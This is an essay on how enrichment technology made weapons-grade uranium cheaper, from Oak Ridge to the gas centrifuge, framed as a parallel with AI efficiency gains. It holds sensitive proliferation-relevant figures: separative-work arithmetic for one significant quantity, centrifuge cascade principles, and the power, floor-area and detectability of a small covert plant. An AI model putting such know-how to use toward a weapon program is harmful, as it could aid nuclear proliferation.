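# How new enrichment technology made weapons-grade uranium cheaper to produce, and the parallel with AI efficiency gains

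## The fixed threshold and how the cost of reaching it is measured

Uranium enrichment raises the share of one isotope, uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations run on slightly enriched uranium and a uranium bomb needs very highly enriched uranium, but the same kinds of machine can produce both. Engineers have been making those machines cheaper since the Second World War. The first American plants, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, took a factory city to run. The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates isotopes by weight, later did the same work in ordinary-looking industrial buildings. In November 2026, American regulators licensed a plant in Kentucky that would use lasers. The amount of enriched uranium in a simple bomb has hardly changed over that time, because it depends on how uranium nuclei behave, which engineers cannot change.

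Similarly, better algorithms keep lowering the computation a developer needs to reach a given level of AI performance, so smaller companies can later build capabilities that only the richest could build at first. Whether the comparison is sound depends on details of the nuclear case, starting with what stays fixed and what gets cheaper.

### Why the material is the expensive part

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. The two isotopes have the same number of protons, and therefore nearly identical chemistry, but uranium-238 has three more neutrons. When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, or fission, releasing energy and several new neutrons that can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. In a bomb, this reaction must run on fast neutrons, which have not slowed down since fission released them, and it must multiply before heat and pressure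 blow the metal apart. Uranium-238 cannot sustain such a reaction by itself, and it absorbs or slows neutrons that could have split uranium-235, so most of it must be removed to make a bomb.

Specialists classify enriched uranium by its share of uranium-235. Anything under 20% is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and most power reactors use LEU of 3 to 5%. Anything from 20% up is highly enriched uranium (HEU). "Weapons-grade" usually means about 90%. Friess, Kütt and colleagues explain in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that weapon makers prefer this level because it keeps the mass of the explosive down.

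Chemistry barely distinguishes uranium-235 from uranium-238, so nearly every enrichment process has relied, directly or indirectly, on the difference in their weight, which the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts at 1.27%. In gaseous diffusion, the method that supplied most weapons uranium in the early Cold War, pumps force a uranium gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. According to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), one pass multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by no more than 1.004, a figure called the separation factor. Going from 0.7% to 90% uranium-235 means raising that ratio more than a thousandfold, so a diffusion plant needs well over a thousand stages, each with its own pumps, connected in a series called a cascade.

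The accounts of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, reflect this. It cost roughly $2 billion. More than four-fifths of that went to the sites that made uranium and plutonium, and about 4% to the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the weapons. For uranium the design was the easy part, comparatively speaking: the United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having set one off in a test. More than sixty years later Wood and colleagues still called the production of fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. (Plutonium, which forms in reactors and which chemical plants then extract from the used fuel, is a second route to a weapon.)

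Knowledge of how to design a bomb has been spreading for decades, so a government that wants to stop others from building one has good reason to watch the material, and its price matters a great deal.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

People who say that a bomb takes a fixed amount of uranium may have any of three things in mind.

The physical threshold is the critical mass, at which each fission causes, on average, exactly one more. Above it, the reaction grows. A small lump of uranium has a lot of surface for its volume, so most neutrons escape through the surface before they split anything. In a bigger lump, more of them hit a nucleus. For a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 metal, the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) gives a critical mass of 48 kg. The figure changes with the metal's density, shape, enrichment and surroundings,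 but the underlying quantities (how readily a nucleus captures a neutron, how many neutrons a fission releases) are constants of nature.

The administrative threshold is a number that an institution has chosen. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-affiliated body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making an explosive device "cannot be excluded" (2022 IAEA glossary, quoted in Moore 2025, *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*). For HEU it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, for LEU 75 kg, and for plutonium 8 kg. These values allow for losses in processing, and the agency warns against confusing them with critical masses. Moore also objects to calling them the minimum for a bomb, as people often do. The agency uses them to schedule inspections often enough that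 nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits. The 20% line between LEU and HEU is also administrative. The IAEA treats uranium above it as directly usable in weapons and uranium below it as needing further enrichment first.

The strategic threshold is the harm that one weapon can do. The first three nuclear explosions, in the New Mexico desert and over Hiroshima and Nagasaki, each released as much energy as 10,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, and the National Research Council expected a new nuclear state to aim for the same range. The Hiroshima bomb killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945. Later weapons are far more powerful, but a 1945 bomb is still as deadly as it was then. A government has to behave differently when an enemy has one such weapon, whether that enemy was the first country to build one or the tenth. The advantage a single bomb gives its owner does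 vary with the means of delivering it and with how neighbors respond.

### How fixed is it?

Of the three thresholds, the physical one is the closest to being fixed. The physical constants do not change, but the amount of metal a weapon needs also depends on who designs it. The National Research Council notes that a weapon might use considerably less material than the bare-sphere critical mass. Official bodies therefore plan around different amounts. Moore reports that for plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg and the IAEA uses 8 kg, because they make different assumptions about the adversary.

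If the IAEA halved its plutonium figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, on a budget that Moore describes as chronically short. This is one reason member states find the subject so sensitive. The agency's values for uranium have not changed since its first glossary in 1980. A factor of two matters much less for the economics of enrichment, because the electricity needed per bomb has fallen by a factor of 20 to 50, as the figures below show. The saving from better design also goes mostly to experienced weapon makers, since a country building its first bomb would probably want a margin of safety and use more material.

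The 20% line is more open to challenge. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues argue in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (*Science*, 2024) that the practical limit for weapons is below it. They examine high-assay LEU (HALEU), the upper part of the LEU range, which many designers of small reactors want as fuel. Most of those designers favor 19.75% enrichment, just under the line.

Kemp and colleagues trace the 20% threshold to policy decisions rather than a boundary discovered by physicists. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission was planning to export research reactors and asked Los Alamos which enrichments were dangerous. Los Alamos concluded that uranium below 10% was unusable in a weapon in any quantity, and that uranium between 10 and 20% could be used if someone had enough of it. The commission still allowed exports of up to 20%, in limited quantities, partly because reactors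 running on lower enrichments would have cost more. A study in the mid-1960s led to domestic security rules that exempted everything under 20%, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, adopted the same figure. It is unclear why the regulators set aside the earlier finding, since the details are still secret. Kemp and colleagues suggest that doing so seemed harmless when only research reactors used such fuel, in small amounts. The planned reactors would each hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms. The *Science* paper recommends that Congress order a new review by the weapons laboratories, and that power-reactor fuel either stay below 10 to 12% or get the same protection as highly enriched uranium.

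The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied in an open letter that it was unconvinced. It wrote that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than sixty years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It also argued that turning reactor fuel into a working explosive would be highly complex, and impossible for some fuel types, and that the United States should not change an international threshold alone. The society also objected that the proposed review had its conclusion decided in advance.

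Much of this concerns whether anyone would get away with diverting HALEU, not whether the material would work in a weapon. On the second point, the society questioned the assumptions behind the estimates but deferred to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads. The society also accused the paper of treating any uranium with a finite critical mass as usable in weapons. That seems unfair, since Kemp and colleagues also estimated explosive yields, though they had to rely on open literature and acknowledge that the exact values of some inputs come from classified tests. Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, neither endorsed nor rejected the claim in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (2025). She wrote that her agency had evaluated the risks in largely classified reports and was finalizing plans to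 commission a study from the National Academies. Outsiders cannot settle the question without those reports. Friess and colleagues, writing for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, accept that HALEU enriched above 10% could "in theory" make a practical weapon, and note that the IAEA keeps its threshold at 20%.

Nobody in the dispute thinks the physics has changed since 1954. The amount of uranium a weapon needs climbs steeply as enrichment falls, until at the 3 to 5% of ordinary reactor fuel no explosive chain reaction is possible. Regulators chose a threshold within this range, taking into account reactor costs and how much material was around at the time, and the amount of material is now changing. The dispute doesn't affect weapons-grade uranium, the material whose falling cost matters most here.

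### Separative work

Separative work measures the work of enriching uranium, whatever machine does it, and so allows a comparison between a wartime factory and a modern centrifuge hall. The British theoretical physicist Paul Dirac worked out the theory during the Second World War.

An enrichment plant takes in a mass F of feed and splits it into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste, which the industry calls tails. Write f, p and w for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears on the way, so F = P + W, and no uranium-235 disappears either, so F×f = P×p + W×w. Together these give the feed required:

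F = P × (p − w) / (f − w)

The separative work is then

SW = P×V(p) + W×V(w) − F×V(f)

where V is Dirac's value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)]

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the material gets purer in either direction. Separative work is the total "value" of what comes out minus the total value of what went in. Dirac chose this function because, for a machine that separates only slightly, it makes the work done per unit of gas the same whether the gas is at 1% or 50%. Each machine can therefore have a single rating, and a plant's rating is the sum of its machines' ratings. When masses are in kilograms, the unit is the separative work unit (SWU). It has the dimensions of mass, and Wood and colleagues stress that it does not measure energy.

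Take one significant quantity as the example. To hold 25 kg of uranium-235, a batch of 90% uranium has to weigh about 28 kg. Let the feed be natural uranium at 0.711% and the tails 0.3%. The feed required is 28 × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 6,110 kg. Some 6 tonnes of natural uranium go in, 28 kg come out as product, and the rest is tails. The value function gives 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. Per kilogram of product, with about 218 kg of feed and 217 kg of tails, that makes

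1.76 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU

and for all 28 kg about 5,400 SWU. The National Research Council arrives at nearly the same place for slightly purer uranium: 200 SWU and 226 kg of feed per kilogram at 93%.

The operator chooses the 0.3% tails level. One with cheap machines and expensive uranium will extract more uranium-235 from each tonne. With tails of 0.2%, the same 28 kg would take less feed (4.9 tonnes) but more separative work (about 6,400 SWU). Any figure for the SWU needed to make a bomb therefore depends on an assumed tails level.

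Fueling one large power reactor takes about 140,000 SWU a year, according to the World Nuclear Association, and the world's enrichment plants had a total capacity of 61.5 million SWU a year in 2022. A plant just large enough to supply one such reactor could do the enrichment in the example in about two weeks.

### The same job at two prices

The example takes 5,400 SWU with any technology, but the electricity needed per SWU varies. The World Nuclear Association gives about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU for gaseous diffusion and about 50 for modern centrifuges. Diffusion would therefore use 13.5 million kilowatt-hours and centrifuges 270,000. Spread over a year, diffusion would draw a steady 1,500 kilowatts, while centrifuges would draw 31 kilowatts, roughly what two dozen American homes use.

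Other estimates of the gap are smaller. In 2005 the National Research Council put centrifuge plants at 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU and diffusion plants at 2,000 to 3,000, and described centrifuges as needing 20 to 30 times less power. The saving is between twentyfold and fiftyfold, depending on which plants one counts and when. It came entirely from the machines, since the 28 kg, the 6 tonnes and the 5,400 SWU did not change.

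The work is also spread very unevenly across the steps from ore to bomb material. The figures below come from applying the formula to the same 28 kg, assuming the waste from every step contains 0.3% uranium-235.

| Enrichment reached | Uranium still in process | Work done so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 6,110 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 4% (typical reactor fuel) | 680 kg | 3,580 SWU | 66% |
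| 20% (the HEU line) | 130 kg | 4,880 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,280 SWU | 98% |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | 28 kg | 5,400 SWU | 100% |

Two-thirds of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 4%, the level suitable for an ordinary power station. The early stages take the most work because the plant has to process tonnes of material to remove most of the uranium-238, after which there is little left to process (see the middle column). The National Research Council is more cautious, describing reactor grade as "half way or more" in terms of enrichment work.

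A country that already makes reactor fuel therefore needs about 1,800 more SWU to produce a significant quantity, rather than 5,400. This is also why governments worried so much about Iran's stock of 60% uranium, which needed hardly any further work. A country with a civilian enrichment industry does most of the work of producing weapons material even if no one has decided to produce it, and cheaper machines make such an industry easier to acquire.

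### What to count as cost

Electricity is the easiest cost to compare but probably matters least to a government that badly wants a bomb. The market price of enrichment is another possible measure, but it leaves out much of what a new producer has to spend. The National Research Council gave a commercial price of about $100 per SWU in 2005. At that price, the enrichment in the example would cost $540,000, but no country could have bought a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium for that amount. The price came from a market in reactor fuel, served by a few companies with enormous plants already built. A newcomer has to pay for research, failed prototypes, construction and often smuggling before the first SWU, and these sums are much harder to find out. Where the records allow it, the cost of developing a technology should be listed separately from the cost of building and running a plant.

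An enrichment program also needs people, a requirement that money only partly measures. The number of people matters, as does the rarity of their skills, including tacit knowledge, which they can't get from documents and learn by working with someone who already has it. This requirement can grow while the others shrink. A centrifuge plant is smaller than a diffusion plant and uses far less power, yet the National Research Council calls centrifuge technology "extremely demanding".

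Floor area determines whether a program needs a whole valley or one hall on an industrial estate. Time is measured in two parts, the years from the decision to the first working plant and the weeks or months a working plant then needs to make a significant quantity. Diplomats are referring to the second part when they talk about breakout, the use of existing enrichment capacity to produce weapons material before others can respond. That time gets shorter as capacity grows, and is shorter still if the country starts with a stock of LEU.

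Another measure is visibility to outsiders, which depends on several of the others. A plant that draws a great deal of power needs heavy transmission lines and gives off heat. Wood and colleagues put a diffusion plant at about 10,000 watts per square meter of floor and a typical centrifuge plant at about 160. The centrifuge figure is comparable to that of a building where people prepare food, and is too low for infrared cameras to pick out. An intelligence service can therefore search for a diffusion plant from above, but to find a centrifuge plant it more or less has to know already where to look.

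## Oak Ridge, 1943 to 1945: the first production of weapons-grade uranium

The United States built its first enrichment plants without knowing whether any of them would work. In May 1942 the scientists directing the bomb program were considering three methods of enriching uranium and a reactor that would make plutonium. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history (Gosling, 2010), they saw no clear front-runner among the four, so they recommended developing all of them as fast as possible. By then they had plenty of money, and they feared that Germany was ahead.

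In November 1942, General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the project, and his advisers set aside the centrifuge method and took the others straight to full-scale plants, without the pilot plants that manufacturers normally use to find their mistakes. President Roosevelt approved the program on December 28, 1942. The Army was already taking over 59,000 acres near Knoxville, Tennessee, for what became Oak Ridge, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes within weeks.

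### Three plants for one bomb

Y-12, the first plant to deliver enriched uranium, separated the isotopes electromagnetically. Its machines, called calutrons, sent a beam of electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field. The field bent the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two isotopes landed in different collectors. A beam carries so little uranium that a single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235. Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who championed the method, proposed to increase the output with huge magnets and many beams. The magnets would have needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

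The first array of calutrons started up in the fall of 1943, but vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnet coils. Groves shut the array down in December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. A second array did little better, but by the end of February 1944 it had produced about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12%.

Groves started building K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, before anyone had a porous barrier that worked, and the plant was a third complete before engineers solved the problem, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The first design had 4,600 stages and would have reached 90% enrichment, according to the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, in its own history. In August 1943 planners cut the target to 36.6%, which left Y-12 to do the remaining enrichment. The main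 K-25 plant ended up with 2,892 stages.

S-50 was a late addition. It used thermal diffusion, in which a liquid uranium compound fills the gap between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter isotope tends to gather near the hot wall and rise. A government committee had dismissed the idea in 1940, but the physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it for the Navy. In April 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, suggested to Groves that even slightly enriched uranium from Abelson's process would help as feed for Y-12. Groves had a much larger copy built beside K-25's power station, which could supply the steam. The K-25 Atomic History Center's *Power House Area / S-50* dates the groundbreaking to July 6 and the first delivery to the end of October. (Gosling has the contractor starting only in late September, which is hard to square with a delivery in October.)

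The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* confirms that all three processes supplied uranium-235 for the Hiroshima bomb. Y-12 operated alone for most of 1944. Later the plants operated as a chain, with S-50 enriching the uranium slightly, K-25 taking it further and Y-12 finishing it. K-25's product in April 1945 was only 1.1% uranium-235, but by the separative-work formula, with the same 0.3% tails as before, going from 0.7% to 1.1% takes more than a fifth of the work of reaching 90%. The richer feed also made the calutrons more productive. A calutron processes roughly the same number of atoms whatever the mixture, so feed with 50% more uranium-235 gives about 50% more product.

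K-25 did not make weapons-grade uranium by itself until December 1946, according to Y-12's *A brief overview of some historical details of Oak Ridge, part 2* (2013). The calutrons therefore did the final enrichment of the bomb's uranium.

### The bill

The costs below come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) converted them to 2012 dollars and separated operating costs from plant costs, which were probably construction and other one-off spending. For Y-12 and K-25, the months run from Roosevelt's approval, and for S-50 from Oppenheimer's suggestion.

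| | Y-12 | K-25 | S-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Electromagnetic | Gaseous diffusion | Thermal diffusion |
| Cost through 1945 | $478 million | $512 million | $16 million |
| Cost in 2012 dollars | $7.6 billion | $8.2 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Share spent on plant | 63% | 89% | 68% |
| First product | February 1944 | March 1945 | October 1944 |
| Months to first product | 14 | 27 | 6 |

Together the three plants cost just over $1 billion, which is about $16 billion in 2012 dollars and roughly $22 billion in 2026 dollars. These conversions are imprecise because they depend on the price index used. The site's headquarters and central utilities, which also served a pilot plutonium plant, added $156 million.

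The cost of developing the technology is harder to isolate. The accounts list only $70 million for research and development across the whole Manhattan Project, but the engineers had no pilot plants and did much of their development on the production machines, so those costs appear under Y-12 and K-25.

K-25 employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, enclosed 44 acres under a single roof, and by 1945 consumed nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) by R. Scott Kemp, first author of the HALEU paper discussed earlier. This description is often repeated, and Milan quotes the passage in full in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*.

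Other histories support the first two figures. The Department of Energy also gives 12,000 workers, and Gosling gives the main building's size as 2 million square feet, or 46 acres. The 12,000 workers were only some of the people involved. Y-12 had hired and trained almost 5,000 operators and maintenance workers before its first array ran properly, and the builders' camp beside K-25 grew to 15,000 people, including families. Planners had laid out Oak Ridge for 13,000 residents, but it had 75,000 by September 1945.

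The comparison with Detroit is almost certainly wrong. Using wartime records, the physicist Cameron Reed found in *Kilowatts to Kilotons* that all of Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945, its peak month of the war. That is an average of 269 megawatts, or 0.9% of American generation. Most of it went to Y-12. The site's transmission lines could carry 310 megawatts, including 200 for Y-12, which left at most 110 for K-25 and everything else. Detroit had a little over 1% of the country's population. If its residents and arms factories used only the national average per head, the city drew roughly 360 megawatts, so K-25 used less than a third as much electricity as Detroit.

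Reed was checking an even larger claim by Kenneth Nichols, the Army's district engineer, that Oak Ridge consumed one-seventh of all the electricity in the United States. Gosling and the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* both repeat it. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the site's share of the Tennessee Valley Authority's capacity, which was about one-eighth.

By the corrected figures, Y-12 used 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours between November 1943 and July 1945, about a hundred times the energy the Hiroshima bomb released. A mature gaseous diffusion plant could have enriched one significant quantity with less than a hundredth of the electricity Y-12 used. The bomb held more than one significant quantity, so the real gap was narrower, but the first weapons-grade uranium still took far more energy than gaseous diffusion would have needed, and that technology is now considered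 wasteful.

### Why the centrifuge lost

In 1940, many scientists expected the centrifuge to prove the best way to enrich uranium. A centrifuge spins a tube of uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope moves toward the wall and the lighter one stays nearer the center. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia had separated chlorine isotopes this way in 1934, and he received much of the early government money for uranium research.

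The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* describes how engineers tried to scale up the centrifuge. Harold Urey, who led the work at Columbia University, estimated that a plant producing a kilogram of very pure uranium-235 a day would need 40,000 to 50,000 machines. A plant producing 100 grams a day, or one significant quantity about every eight months, looked possible with 6,000, and Westinghouse offered to deliver 1,000 a month. But Beams's experimental machine achieved only 60% of the separation that theory predicted, so even the smaller plant might need 25,000. Westinghouse's full-size model also shook violently at certain speeds, and its seals, motors, shafts and bearings failed.

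The bearings were a basic difficulty. A plant needs thousands of rotors, each spinning at very high speed for months, but the wartime machines ran only briefly before something broke. A much simpler bearing, which nobody on the project had, later solved the problem.

In November 1942 Groves's committee therefore left the centrifuge out of the full-scale program but continued a small research effort. On January 19, 1944, Groves told James Conant, a senior science adviser to the project, that extending the work further was not justified. By then the centrifuge was more developed than its reputation suggests. Reed found in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* that engineers had run a full-scale prototype at close to production speed, that pilot units had come near the theoretical enrichment, and that plans for production plants existed.

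Gaseous diffusion also had an unsolved problem. When the committee chose it over the centrifuge, the Columbia team developing it had no usable barrier and had not yet produced any uranium-235. Several weeks later a review panel ranked it first among the methods. By the summer of 1944 even the British, its earliest champions, had given up on it, but it succeeded. The centrifuge might also have succeeded with K-25's budget, though building 25,000 precision machines by 1945 would have been very hard for Westinghouse. A method that promised to be cheap in 1950 was no use to Groves, who needed uranium before the war ended.

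### Did it take a great industrial power?

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had predicted that no one could make a bomb without turning a whole country into a factory. When he saw the project, he reportedly told a colleague that the Americans had done just that. In the years after the war, people still assumed that only the wealthiest industrial countries could afford a gaseous diffusion plant, so those concerned about the spread of weapons paid far more attention to plutonium, according to the preface of *Uranium enrichment and nuclear weapon proliferation* (Krass, 1983).

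The war gave them good reason to think so. German scientists understood much of the physics, but Wellerstein points out that they never came close to an industrial program. Britain did the pioneering work on gaseous diffusion but could not spare the resources to finish it during the war. The United States managed it fairly comfortably, since the entire Manhattan Project cost about $7 of every $1,000 the country spent on the war.

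Some of the cost, however, came from haste. Sixteen months after Hiroshima, K-25 was making weapons-grade uranium without the other plants. S-50 had already closed, and the operators no longer needed Y-12's calutrons for uranium. If Groves had known in 1942 that gaseous diffusion would work, and had been willing to wait until the end of 1946, he could have done without Y-12 and S-50, which together account for 49% of the cost of the three plants. The true saving would have been smaller, because the Army also built an extension to K-25 to raise its output. But a slower program could have avoided some of the rebuilding at Y-12, where engineers redesigned equipment already under construction and then altered it again to take K-25's product. Haste and pursuing several methods at once might together explain about half the cost.

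A later country would also have known from the start that the method worked, and it could have built a smaller plant. K-25 was originally designed to produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, or nearly fifteen significant quantities a year. But a diffusion plant does not shrink in proportion to its output. Even a plant for one bomb a year needs almost as many stages to reach 90%, though each stage can be smaller. Most governments in 1950 could not have afforded even a quarter of Oak Ridge's cost.

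The postwar belief was therefore reasonable for gaseous diffusion, but it was a mistake to extend it to enrichment in general, because the American program had chosen its methods for their chance of delivering a bomb during the war. Groves's argument against the centrifuge depended on that deadline, and after 1945 engineers had time to work on the centrifuge's bearings.

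## The gas centrifuge, 1950s and 1960s: a much smaller plant for the same material

Engineers in the Soviet Union solved the centrifuge's mechanical problems within a decade of the war. The Soviets had brought in German and Austrian scientists, some of them prisoners of war, to work on uranium. The resulting machine was small and reliable, and it eventually replaced gaseous diffusion almost everywhere.

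### How a centrifuge separates isotopes

Enrichment plants first turn uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when gently heated. A centrifuge spins this gas in a tube, which pushes the heavier molecules toward the wall slightly more than the lighter ones. Because this separation is small, designers make the gas circulate slowly along the tube, one way near the wall and the other way near the center. The two streams exchange molecules as they pass, and the difference builds up along the tube, so gas drawn off at one end is noticeably richer in uranium-235 than gas drawn off at the other.

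In gaseous diffusion, the speed at which a molecule passes through a porous barrier depends on the square root of its weight. The two kinds of uranium hexafluoride molecule weigh 349 and 352 units, so the separation factor cannot exceed √(352/349), or about 1.004, however well the barrier is made. In a centrifuge, separation depends on the difference in weight (three units) and increases with the speed of rotation, so a stronger and faster machine separates better. Centrifuges typically reach a separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

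### Zippe's machine

Soviet physicists had considered the centrifuge before the war. Fritz Lange, a refugee from Nazi Germany, worked on one in Kharkov in 1940. According to Oleynikov (2000), the Soviet program then turned to gaseous diffusion because it had worked in the United States and Soviet spies had obtained blueprints of the Oak Ridge plant. The centrifuge became a side project for the foreign scientists.

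One of them, Manfred von Ardenne, recalled that Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb program, told him to build an atomic bomb. Von Ardenne feared he would never see Germany again if he did, so he offered to work on enrichment instead. His institute occupied a former sanatorium near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. Max Steenbeck, a former director at Siemens, led the centrifuge research there with a group that grew to between 60 and 100 Germans and Russians. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist who had researched radar and aircraft for the German military, arrived from a prison camp in the summer of 1946 and took charge of the experiments.

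Few people expected much of them. A returned prisoner later told American intelligence that one of the German scientists doubted the centrifuge would ever have an industrial use. In an interview quoted in *Who Invented the Centrifuge?* (Broad, 2004), Zippe remembered that "everybody was laughing". After years of tinkering, the group had a machine that could run for long periods without breaking.

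The changes that made the centrifuge work were modest. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarizes research by Kemp, who found that they needed no special materials and that most of the engineering ideas dated from around 1900. Kemp concludes that the wartime American centrifuge failed because its designers never developed a preliminary design far enough, not because 1940s technology was inadequate. Even so, Steenbeck's group took about six years, longer than the United States took to build the bomb, so a working centrifuge might still have come too late for Groves.

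Western accounts credit Steenbeck and Zippe, but Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia’s Uranium Enrichment Complex*, attributes the critical step to a proposal by Russian experts in early 1952. Since Russians and Germans worked in the same group, both versions may be partly right. The Soviet government approved a pilot plant of 2,435 centrifuges in October 1955 and a large plant in August 1960, which came into operation between 1962 and 1964.

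The Soviet authorities tried to stop the foreigners from taking the knowledge with them. According to a declassified CIA report, they took all the Germans at Sukhumi off secret work in the fall of 1952 and sent the first group home only after a "cooling off" period of about two and a half years. Zippe left in 1956 and could not take any documents with him, but Bernstein writes in *Where Those Reactors and Centrifuges Came From* that he was able to reconstruct the work anyway.

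American intelligence found him soon after his release. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) brought him to Washington in early 1957 for a full briefing, and the next year it hired him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, where Jesse Beams had developed the wartime machine. By 1960 a small laboratory in Charlottesville had a working version of the Soviet centrifuge. The project was not secret, and its progress reports included diagrams and photographs.

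The AEC then asked Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge, to connect the machines into a cascade. In February 1960, Union Carbide had seen no sign that anyone had successfully run even two centrifuges together, although the Soviet Union was already running large numbers of them. Within 15 months, a team of no more than 15 people had learned to make every component and was running a cascade at 80% efficiency, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified records. K-25 had needed thousands of people before it produced anything, though the centrifuge team had Zippe's design and the support of a large nuclear contractor, which most countries would not have.

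### Why the cost fell

One reason centrifuge plants are smaller is that they need fewer stages. Going from natural uranium to 90% enrichment multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about 1,260. If each stage multiplies the ratio by 1.004, that takes about 1,800 stages. Real diffusion plants need more, because their barriers are imperfect and they use extra stages to recover uranium-235 from the waste. K-25's first design had 4,600. If each stage multiplies the ratio by 1.2, it takes about 39 stages, and at 1.5, about 18. In practice, even the first generation of centrifuges needed only 30 to 40.

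A centrifuge plant holds less uranium than a diffusion plant because it has far fewer stages and the gas inside each machine is very thin. The operators of a diffusion plant have to fill thousands of vessels, and the pipes between them, before the last stage produces anything useful. A centrifuge cascade reaches steady production much sooner.

The centrifuge also avoids pumping, the main use of electricity in a diffusion plant. Gas loses pressure as it passes through a barrier, so a pump has to compress it again at the next stage, and this happens thousands of times. The pumps also produce heat, so the plant needs cooling equipment. A centrifuge needs energy to get up to speed, but after that its motor mostly has to overcome friction.

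The Soviet Union replaced diffusion with centrifuges at four sites, finishing around 1990. According to Bukharin, electricity use fell about tenfold while enrichment capacity doubled or tripled, so each SWU took 20 to 30 times less electricity. That agrees well with the National Research Council's comparison of the two technologies.

Centrifuge plants save space because they can be built small, not because they do much more work per square meter. A diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts per square meter of floor and a centrifuge plant about 160, but the diffusion plant also uses about 50 times as much electricity per SWU, so both do roughly 30 SWU of work per square meter a year. A diffusion plant for one bomb a year still needs thousands of stages, whereas a centrifuge stage consists of many small machines running side by side, and a country that wants less uranium can install fewer of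 them. *All Spun Up*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes centrifuge plants as modular, and a government can start with a few machines and add more as it learns.

### A bomb a year from a cafeteria

According to Kemp's 2014 article, as quoted by Milan, by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp estimated that in 2014 it might cost as little as $20 million.

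The power and floor area are plausible. Modern centrifuges need a steady 31 kilowatts to produce one significant quantity a year, and at 160 watts per square meter they would occupy about 190 square meters, the size of a modest cafeteria. The machines of 1960 were less efficient. Wilhelm Groth, a centrifuge researcher at the University of Bonn, estimated that they used a tenth as much power as diffusion, which would mean about 150 kilowatts for the same output. A diesel generator can supply either amount, although the older machines would need a larger hall. Union Carbide expected a small plant to draw 4 megawatts, perhaps because it assumed poorer machines or several bombs a year. The hundreds or thousands of megawatts it gave for diffusion fit the huge American plants, which produced far more uranium.

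The price is harder to check. K-25 cost $8.2 billion in 2012 dollars, about 400 times as much as Kemp's plant, but its planned output was nearly 15 significant quantities a year. Per bomb of annual output, K-25 cost closer to 30 times as much, and some of that difference reflects the haste of wartime construction. Kemp's figure is also a low estimate for a plant, and a new program has to pay for research first. In April 1960 AEC staff proposed an expanded American development program costing $2 million a year, or roughly $16 million in 2014 dollars, but the commission apparently chose something smaller. A few years of such research could cost more than the plant, but many governments could still afford it.

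### Harder to find, quicker to convert

Before the centrifuge, intelligence services could look for enrichment by tracking electricity use. According to an account on Wellerstein's blog, a Soviet magazine once published a photograph of the inside of a power station near Sverdlovsk, and CIA analysts spent several months working out where its power went. They discovered a diffusion plant because so much of the power was going to an unknown customer. Plutonium production can also be detected from far away, because processing the reactor fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that shows up in air samples.

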